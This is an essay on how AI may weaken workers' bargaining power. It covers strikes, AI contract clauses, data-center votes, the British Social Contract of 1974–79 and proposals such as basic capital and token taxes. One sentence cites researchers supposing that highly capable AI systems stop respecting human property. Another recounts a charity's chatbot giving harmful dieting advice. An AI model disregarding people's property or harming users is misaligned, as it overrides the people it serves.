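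Journalists are now testing how much leverage office workers have. On November 17, 2026, the 300 unionized employees of the news agency Reuters in the United States authorized a strike, with 96 percent in favor on a turnout of 94 percent (Gruenberg 2026, *Nationwide, Reuters journalists authorize strike*). They want higher wages and protections against AI. If their bargaining committee calls the strike, it will be the first open-ended one there since 1980 (Culpepper 2026, *Reuters journalists authorize strike amid concerns over AI protections and wages*). The union at *The New York Times* rallied for AI protections in May. Smith (2026), in *As AI Threatens Tech Workers, Their Workplaces Become Sites of Class Struggle*, argues that technology workers need to organize in ways that go beyond labor law and disputes in a single workplace.

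Union contract clauses on AI can bind an employer. In late 2025 an arbitrator ruled that the news company Politico had broken its contract by introducing AI features without the notice and human oversight it had promised. But few workers have such clauses. In a survey by UNI Europa, the European federation of service unions, only 20 percent of responding unions had an agreement covering AI. Collective bargaining is far more common in these unions' countries than in the United States, so the American share is probably lower.

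### Can AI keep a struck employer running?

A strike does little harm to an employer if AI can do the strikers' work. No well-documented case yet shows a large employer using AI to keep operating through a long strike, but some smaller disputes come close.

In May 2025, while video-game performers were still on strike, *Fortnite* introduced a Darth Vader character that spoke with players in an AI version of the late actor James Earl Jones's voice, with his family's consent. SAG-AFTRA filed a charge with the labor board, arguing that the company had failed to bargain over replacing work that its members could do. The character did not decide the strike, but AI was doing work that voice actors normally do.

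In 2023, soon after its helpline staff voted to unionize, the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, announced that it would close the helpline and direct people to a chatbot. The charity took the chatbot down within days of reports that it was giving harmful dieting advice, but the staff did not get their jobs back. AI systems have improved a great deal since then, and an employer who tried the same thing in 2026 might well succeed.

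In Berlin, TikTok content moderators went on strike in July 2025 over a plan to replace about 150 of them with AI and outside contractors. They could only threaten to stop doing work that the company had already decided to take from them. The coal miners of 1950 had more leverage because their employers needed them to run the new machines.

### Ballots, polls and state laws

People whose employers don't need them may still have leverage over AI companies as voters, because data centers need land, power and water, and local governments usually have a say over all three. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures on data centers, by CNBC's count, and opposed the industry in nearly every one. The industry's only win came in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained of utility bills, water use and air pollution, according to the news site Capital B, so the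 votes were mostly about the effects of living near a data center rather than jobs.

But AI companies can build data centers in whichever town says yes, much as Danish unions in the 1890s could strike one firm at a time. Towns would need to act together, or have their states act for them, to demand more than cheaper electricity or a new fire station. They would also need to act early, because a town has much less to offer once the data center is finished. Unions are divided too, since construction workers gain from the building boom and construction was among the industries where unions grew most in 2025, according to Jacobin.

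Public opinion favors limits on AI in principle. An AP-NORC poll in October 2026 found that most American adults think AI is developing too fast, and 68 percent approved of labor unions in a 2025 Gallup poll. But the share of workers in unions halved after 1983 despite broad approval of unions, and people who dislike AI may not vote on that basis.

State laws on AI at work mostly require disclosure or prohibit discrimination. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate and required them to tell workers when they use it in decisions such as hiring and firing. New York asks companies that report mass layoffs whether automation was a cause, though almost none said yes in the first year. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill in 2025 that would have stopped employers from relying on software alone to fire people. None of these laws lets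 workers block automation. Another Illinois law comes closer because it reserves therapy for licensed professionals, which keeps employers dependent on them. Other licensed professions are likely to seek similar laws, but these would not help call center workers.

### Signs that the loss is permanent

Workers' leverage rises and falls with the economy, so one weak year is little evidence of a permanent loss. If the loss were permanent, workers would still be unable to get better terms after the economy improved.

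| What to watch | Late 2026 | Sign of a lasting loss |
|---|---|---|
| Real pay when unemployment is low | Pay up 3.0%, prices up 3.7% | Pay trails productivity for years after inflation settles |
| Labor share by industry | 52.8% across nonfarm business | The share falls most where firms use AI most |
| Hiring | Weak for young people in exposed jobs | Output recovers after a recession and employers do not rehire |
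| Price of consent | Unions still win limits or money | Employers offer nothing for a union's agreement to new machines |
| Output during strikes | No official figures | Struck firms keep nearly all their output |

Union density is a poor measure of how AI affects workers' leverage. It halved for reasons other than AI, and it could even rise while employers needed their workers less, if frightened workers joined unions that could no longer shut anything down. Labor's share of income is more useful, especially when broken down by industry, because an oil shock lowers it across much of the economy at once, while AI should lower it first in software, finance and customer service.

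In the most extreme version of a scenario published by Anthropic, labor's share of national income falls from 60 to 45 percent by 2030 and nearly one in five knowledge workers has no job, as In These Times' *Do AI Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?* reports. Labor's share would have to fall by more than 3 points a year, compared with about 1 point in the latest year by the Bureau's measure. The article also cites a calculation by *The Economist* that AI firms need about $3 trillion in yearly revenue by 2030 to earn a normal return, equal to almost a tenth of today's wages in rich countries. If companies paid for that by cutting payrolls, the money would appear in their accounts before the loss of leverage appeared in union contracts.

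Pay could also give an early warning, because Restrepo's model ties it to the cost of computing power once AI can do a job. If call center pay began to fall with the price of AI services, even in places with few idle workers, employers would be treating workers and AI as substitutes.

The most direct test of workers' leverage is how much a firm can produce while they are on strike, but nobody collects that figure. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts the workers and days involved in a large strike, but not the output lost. Researchers could measure it in industries whose daily output is public. If Reuters journalists walk out, anyone could compare the number of stories the agency publishes each day with the number in the weeks before, and see whether its clients notice the difference.

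## What would make an AI-era settlement last

Unions can still win limits on AI from employers who need their members. If AI later removes that need, the limits will matter only if something else makes employers honor them. People who think AI breaks the precedent expect such terms to lapse once workers can no longer threaten to strike. Their opponents reply that some bargains have far outlived the pressure behind them, such as Bismarck's sickness insurance, which has lasted more than 140 years. But other settlements collapsed within five years, and one of the best-documented failures happened in a country whose unions were near their strongest.

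### The British Social Contract, 1974–79

The Social Contract was a bargain between Britain's Labour Party and the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the national federation of unions. Their leaders drew it up in January 1973, while Labour was in opposition. A Labour government would repeal a 1971 law that restricted strikes, spend more on benefits, subsidize food, control prices and freeze rents. In return, unions would limit their wage claims. Labour took office in March 1974 and soon repealed the law.

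Nobody had settled what would happen to a union that broke its side of the bargain. In July 1974 a member of Parliament asked the prime minister, Harold Wilson, whether the TUC could enforce the contract. Wilson could cite only a TUC report, which expected unions "in difficulties" to ask for advice, according to Hansard (1974), the official record of Parliament. In December another member asked who the partners to the contract were, and a minister replied that it applied to "all members of the community" (Hansard, 1974). National union leaders also did not control most strikes. A royal commission had found in the 1960s that about 95 percent of disputes had no official union approval.

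Prices rose by 26.9 percent in the year to August 1975. By then the government had turned to a formal limit on pay, which the unions and the Labour Party had opposed. *The Labour Government, the Treasury and the £6 pay policy of July 1975* uses archives to explain how the Treasury got the limit it wanted. The Bank of England limited its support for the falling pound, which helped exporters and made a pay limit look urgent.

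The limit on raises was £6 a week, with nothing for people who earned more than £8,500 a year. A worker on £30 a week could get a raise of 20 percent, and one on £100 only 6 percent. In his statement in Hansard (1975), Wilson ruled out criminal penalties for workers and directed the sanctions at employers. A firm that exceeded the limit could not use any part of the raise to justify higher prices, and it could lose government aid and contracts. Wilson also kept a bill in reserve that would make it illegal for employers to exceed the limit.

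The policy worked for about three years. Inflation fell to 7.4 percent by June 1978. Working days lost to large strikes fell from 9.1 million in 1974 to 0.5 million in 1976 (Hansard, 1980). In *The Trade Unions and the 'Winter of Discontent'*, Hay (2015) calls the government remarkably successful at lowering inflation while unemployment stayed roughly stable. But the government stopped keeping its side of the bargain when it borrowed from the International Monetary Fund in 1976 and had to cut the spending it had promised. The flat £6 had also narrowed pay gaps, and Margaret Thatcher, then leader of the opposition, had warned in 1975 that workers would want those gaps back.

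The government then relied on penalizing employers. It acted against 80 firms and one trade association over the 1977–78 pay round (Hansard, 1978). A Conservative motion objected that Parliament had never approved the limit (Hansard, 1978). For the next round James Callaghan, who had replaced Wilson, chose a 5 percent limit on pay rises when prices were rising by about 8 percent. Labour's own conference rejected it. Ford workers went on strike and won 17 percent.

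In December 1978 the House of Commons voted against penalizing private firms. Callaghan gave up the penalties the next day, complaining that the House was "tying one hand behind our backs" (Hansard's *Government Policy*). A minister later told the House that Ford was the only company the government had penalized in that round (Hansard, 1979). Also in December, the government ended a strike at the BBC, the public broadcaster, with a 12 percent raise, to prevent a television blackout at Christmas. Truck drivers and then public employees struck in what newspapers called the Winter of Discontent. Labour lost the May 1979 election to Thatcher.

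Perhaps no pay limit could have held by then. Progressive Britain (2014), a Labour-aligned site, points out that truck and tanker drivers wanted raises of more than 25 percent, and some public employees 40 percent. But opening claims are a poor guide to what people will accept. Hay describes a deal that officials of one public-sector union offered the government on Christmas Eve, on terms less generous to the unions than those the government accepted two months later.

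Hay blames the terms of the bargain more than the lack of sanctions. Ministers had assumed that union members would follow their leaders, but the members withdrew from a policy "from which they got less and less in return." Better enforcement might have kept the unions in for longer and might also have held the government to its spending promises, but the TUC had no way to compel either the unions or the government. The Saltsjöbaden Agreement, by contrast, had given Swedish union leaders the power to stop their members' strikes.

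The winter's strikes were smaller than their reputation suggests. Britain's statistics office, the ONS, attributes most of the 29.5 million working days lost in 1979 to them, but the breakdown in Hansard shows that engineers lost 16 million of those days in a strike that autumn, after Thatcher had taken office. Local government and health workers lost about 3 million in the spring. Even so, Hay argues that without that winter Thatcher could not have confronted the unions as she did. The unions had more than 13 million members in 1979 and have about half that now.

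Some of the Social Contract survived. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 is still in force, and British workers kept the maternity leave that Parliament introduced in 1975. The pay bargain had to be agreed again every year, while the laws stayed in force unless Parliament repealed them. Even Thatcher's governments, which weakened the unions, left many of these individual rights in place.

### What protected the settlements that lasted

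| Settlement | What protected it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| British Social Contract, 1974 | Promises between a party and the unions | About five years |
| Stinnes–Legien Agreement, 1918 | A contract, plus some laws | Contract about five years; works councils until 1933 |
| Treaty of Detroit, 1950 | A renewable contract and the threat of a strike | Its pay formula lasted, with changes, for about 30 years |
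| Danish September Compromise, 1899 | A contract and, from 1910, a court that could fine either side | The ban on strikes during an agreement still applies |
| German sickness insurance, 1883 | Law, and workers who had paid in | Still running |
| Votes for all French men, 1848 | Law | Parliament restricted them after two years |
| Votes for British urban workers, 1867 | Law, and parties that wanted their support | Never withdrawn |
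| South Korean land reform, 1949 | Ownership by farm families | Never reversed |

Contracts lasted when both sides kept needing a new one or when a court could punish a breach. Laws lasted longer, but the French case shows that a law alone does not make a right safe. The most durable terms benefited people who would notice a loss and could make trouble for whoever imposed it.

The table favors the optimists, however, because most of the beneficiaries in it never lost their leverage. Danish employers, for example, still need Danish workers. A fairer test would look at people who won their terms and whose work later stopped being needed.

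Farmers come close to this. Agriculture employed most South Koreans when the government redistributed the land, and it employs about one in twenty today. Farmers kept the land or the proceeds from selling it, and South Korea still protects them with some of the highest farm support among rich countries. In the European Union, agriculture takes nearly a third of the common budget although it employs only about one worker in twenty-five. These groups lost most of their economic weight but kept their benefits through votes and organization. Their small numbers also make them cheap to support, and people still need the food they grow.

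America's retired coal miners are a harder case, since nobody needed their work. Congress rescued their pension plan in 2019, after their union had shrunk to a fraction of its former size. They had a written promise, a recognized grievance and senators from coal states who wanted their votes. This is the best evidence that the terms of a settlement can survive after workers lose their leverage, though again the group cost little to help.

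### Yearly payments, ownership and votes

AI might produce an extreme version of the commitment problem in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, where people can threaten those in power only occasionally. People might be able to threaten the owners of AI now but never again. A promise of payments would then be worth little more than the first few checks. A vote or a share in a company should be worth more, because the holder doesn't need to make a new threat to keep it.

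How long a settlement lasts depends mainly on what happens if nobody acts. Alaska's dividend shrinks unless legislators vote for the full amount each year, whereas shareholders keep their shares unless somebody passes a law or breaks one to take them. If a government has a one-in-ten chance each year of abolishing a payment, the payment has only a 4 percent chance of lasting 30 years. If the yearly risk is one in a hundred, the payment has a 74 percent chance of lasting that long.

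By this reasoning, a transfer can also last, though one that depends on a yearly appropriation is the least secure. American retirees do not own their Social Security benefits, but permanent law authorizes the payments without a yearly vote, and retirees have defended them for generations.

Ownership has also proved easier to take away than the theory suggests. In 2008 Argentina's congress moved more than $20 billion of private pension savings into the state system. In 2010 Hungary's government told about three million people to transfer their private pension accounts to the state or lose future state pension rights, and nearly all of them complied. Both governments were elected, and both needed money. Citizens legally owned the accounts, but a single law was enough to take them because they were entries in a few institutions' books, whereas taking back the land of a million Korean farm families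 would have required soldiers in every village. Shares in AI companies would resemble the pension accounts, since they too would be entries that a government could take by law.

A company can also shrink the public's stake without taking away any of its shares. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion and a public fund owns 10 of its 100 shares, worth $10 billion. If the company gives its managers 100 new shares, the fund owns 10 of 200 shares, worth $5 billion. If investors instead pay full price for the new shares, the fund's stake is still worth $10 billion, but it loses half its voting power. Managers could also move the profitable business into a new company in which the fund has no shares.

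Ordinary shareholders face the same dangers, and company law already gives them some protection. A fund that held the same class of shares as the founders and big investors would be safer than one with special shares, because any rule that took value from the public's shares would also take it from theirs. A constitutional amendment would help further. But ownership would still depend on political power, because courts and legislatures enforce property rights. Growiec and colleagues describe an outcome in which even that enforcement fails because highly capable AI systems stop respecting human property, though their comparison of policies assumes this does not happen.

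Votes are harder to dilute, since a government cannot quietly issue more of them to its supporters. They also let people repair the settlement's other terms. Voters can defend a fund that would otherwise depend on its managers' goodwill, and the fund spares them from having to win their income again at every election.

### Basic income, basic capital and taxes

Growiec and colleagues compare the main proposals for sharing income after transformative AI arrives. A universal basic income pays everyone the same amount. Universal basic capital gives everyone a right to part of the income from capital, for example through equal, non-transferable shares in a public fund. The other proposals are mostly taxes that could pay for a basic income. This table gives the long-run results and main weakness of each proposal.

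| Policy | Income inequality in the long run | Spreads ownership? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | Falls | Yes | Fails if people can sell their shares |
| Tax on capital or compute, paid out as basic income | Falls | No | Owners can move or undervalue their capital |
| Auctioned permits to build chips and robots, paid out as basic income | Falls | No | Countries must agree on a cap |
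| Tax on land or energy, paid out as basic income | Falls somewhat | No | Natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income |
| Tax on consumption, paid out as basic income | Falls somewhat | No | Poor people spend more of what they have |
| Tax on AI use (tokens), paid out as basic income | Hardly changes | No | AI software's share of income shrinks |

An equal payment leaves the gap between any two people as wide as before, so its effect on inequality depends on the tax that funds it. A fixed payment also matters less as the economy grows. If national income rose tenfold, $12,000 would matter about as much as $1,200 does now. The payment would need a rule that raised it with capital income, and owners would have a reason to lobby against that rule. Basic capital needs no such rule, because the value of people's shares rises with the capital.

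In theory, a capital tax can produce the same incomes as basic capital. A tax of 100 percent, with the proceeds shared equally, would match a fund that owned everything. But under the tax, the owners still control the companies and can hide income or move it abroad. Growiec and colleagues offer this as speculation, yet it fits the history of the Alaska dividend, which had no reliable payment rule and shrank. Wealth taxes are similar, since a tax of 2 percent a year on an asset that earns 5 percent takes 40 percent of its income.

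A weakness of basic capital is that people short of money will sell it. In 1992 Russia gave nearly every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and much of Russian industry ended up with a few owners. Growiec and colleagues therefore say nobody should be able to sell or accumulate the holdings.

Their ranking rests on a simple model that leaves out how people and companies would react. It also depends on physical capital, such as chips and robots, becoming the scarce input once AI can do all essential work. If a few companies could keep charging high prices for the best models, a tax on AI services would keep its value longer.

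A tax on tokens is easier to justify in the near term. *Position* proposes adding it to the customer's bill, so that a 10 percent tax on $1 of AI use would raise 10 cents. Companies could not avoid it by moving to a low-tax country, because governments would collect it where the customer is. The cloud companies that run the models would check the number of tokens. If they could not, the tax office would charge a standard amount for each type of model, much as Norway uses standard prices to value oil for tax. These methods do not work reliably yet, and a company that ran a free model on its own computers could avoid the tax.

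*Position* proposes that governments pass the tax early but charge it only once AI profits become very large, to avoid discouraging investment. Legislators can do both by writing the trigger into the law now. A more serious problem is that the tax would apply only to final consumers. A company that replaced its accountants with AI would be a business customer, so its AI use would go untaxed.

Growiec and colleagues expect a token tax to reduce inequality at first, perhaps more than a capital tax would, because ownership of AI companies is so concentrated. Later, they expect software's share of income to fall, and the tax revenue with it. A government could respond to the findings of both papers by passing the tax early and putting the revenue into a fund that bought shares in chips, robots and data centers. Norway used a fund to turn temporary oil income into lasting ownership.

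### What a basic income would cost in the United States

The United States has about 270 million adults. Paying each of them $12,000 a year would cost $3.24 trillion, or about 60 percent of what the federal government collected in 2025. A fund that paid out 4 percent of its value each year would need $81 trillion to cover this, more than the roughly $70 trillion that all the companies on American stock exchanges were worth at the start of 2026.

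Sam Altman's proposed levy, which companies would pay in shares, would build such a fund slowly. Even if the levy covered the whole stock market, at today's prices the fund could pay each adult only about $2,300 a year after ten years and $4,000 after twenty. The market would have to triple for the later payment to reach $12,000. An AI boom might do that, but the fund would also have to pay out nothing for twenty years, and people might need the money much sooner.

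Taxes on existing income are quicker, though their base would change as AI took over work. The next table uses illustrative tax rates of 28 percent on income from work and 20 percent on income from capital.

| Labor share of national income | Revenue from work | Revenue from capital | Total, % of national income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 16.8 | 8.0 | 24.8 |
| 20% | 5.6 | 16.0 | 21.6 |

Revenue falls by 3.2 points, or about an eighth. Raising the tax on capital from 20 to 24 percent would restore it. If AI also made the country much richer, the government would collect more dollars even without a higher rate, so AI would not have to bankrupt governments. The basic income would cost much more, around 12 percent of national income today. Paying for it as well would take a tax on capital of about 39 percent.

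The economy could probably bear such a rate if owners could not avoid it, since many workers already pay a higher rate on their last dollar of income. It is less clear that Congress would impose it. In 2017, after labor's share of income had been falling for years, Congress cut the main corporate tax rate from 35 to 21 percent.

Higher taxes on work could not fill the gap. *Position* reproduces a formula for the most a government can raise by taxing work:

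maximum revenue = *s* ÷ (1 + *e* × *s*)

Here *s* is labor's share of income and *e* measures how strongly people cut their work when taxes rise. If *e* is one half, a drop in labor's share from 60 to 20 percent lowers the maximum from 46 to 18 percent of output.

### Capital flight and countries that own no AI firms

A tax on capital raises little revenue if the capital leaves the country. Capital can leave more easily than workers can, since a company can transfer a patent to a low-tax country just by signing documents. If half of capital income escaped abroad untaxed in the example with a labor share of 20 percent, revenue would fall to 13.6 percent of national income, just over half its original level.

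Governments have three main defenses. They can tax things that cannot move, such as land, electricity and existing data centers. They can charge companies according to their sales in the country, which Growiec and colleagues report as a way to set contributions to a public fund. They can also agree with other governments on a common tax rate. More than 130 countries backed a minimum corporate tax of 15 percent in 2021, but in January 2026 they exempted American multinationals from its main rules after pressure from Washington. Coordination is therefore possible, but the country with the most AI firms can easily weaken it.

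Countries without such firms risk losing much of the income from AI to foreign owners. Growiec and colleagues note that inequality within such a country could fall, because the richest winners live elsewhere, even as the country became poorer. A domestic basic income would then divide a smaller total more evenly.

A token tax would give these countries some revenue, since they could collect it from their own users. *Position* predicts that the United States will threaten tariffs in response, as it has over European taxes on digital services. Canada dropped its digital tax in June 2025, hours before the first payments were due, after President Trump broke off trade talks. A group of countries as large as the European Union would be harder to pressure.

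Rich countries without AI firms can also buy shares in other countries' firms. Norway's fund already holds stakes in most of the world's large technology companies. Poor countries have no such savings, and many of them hoped to develop by offering the cheap labor that AI might replace. No proposal in this group gives them a secure claim on the income.

### Who would bargain for people without jobs

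The Social Contract supposedly covered all members of the community, but only union leaders negotiated it, so people outside the unions had no representative. An AI settlement would leave people out in the same way if unions represented only those who still had jobs, as the dockworkers' union protected its registered members in 1960.

Unemployed people have organized before. In early 1935 the British government cut unemployment relief rates, and hundreds of thousands of people marched in protest, most of them in South Wales. Ministers suspended the cuts within weeks. The unemployed could not strike, but employed miners, churches and local politicians joined them, and an election was due within two years. The National Unemployed Workers' Movement, which helped to organize the protests, faded as rearmament created jobs. If AI kept people out of work permanently, such a movement would not lose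 members to new jobs, but it would still need money, which unemployed people find hard to supply.

A public fund could pay for that representation. The law creating it could set aside a small part of the yearly payout for associations that members chose, much as Hertel-Fernandez wants workers to choose a union's unemployment fund. Members could also elect the trustees and direct how the fund voted its shares, which would give people without jobs a say in the companies that no longer employed them. Elected trustees would be harder to pressure in a budget crisis than trustees who answered to a minister.

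### What would settle the dispute

The United States is already running a small test of whether ownership outlasts transfers. Under a 2025 act, the government puts $1,000 into an investment account for every citizen born from 2025 through 2028. If a later Congress stops making new deposits but leaves the existing accounts alone, even in a budget crisis, the case for early ownership will be stronger. If it taxes the accounts away or borrows from them, Argentina and Hungary will look like better precedents.

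A recession would be a harder test of any larger fund. Researchers could compare what legislators cut first in places that have equally large funds but different rules, such as a constitutional fund that pays equal shares and a fund whose payout needs a yearly vote. They would have to separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the politics that produced them, because places where voters have more power may also write stronger rules.

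Neither test would involve people who had lost their leverage, so the groups to watch are call center workers, freelancers and others whom AI may displace first. If some of them win compensation in writing and governments still honor it ten years after employers have stopped needing them, the pessimists will have lost an important part of their argument. If the payments survive only where there are few recipients, we will learn little from the coal miners' rescue about a country where most people have no work to withhold.
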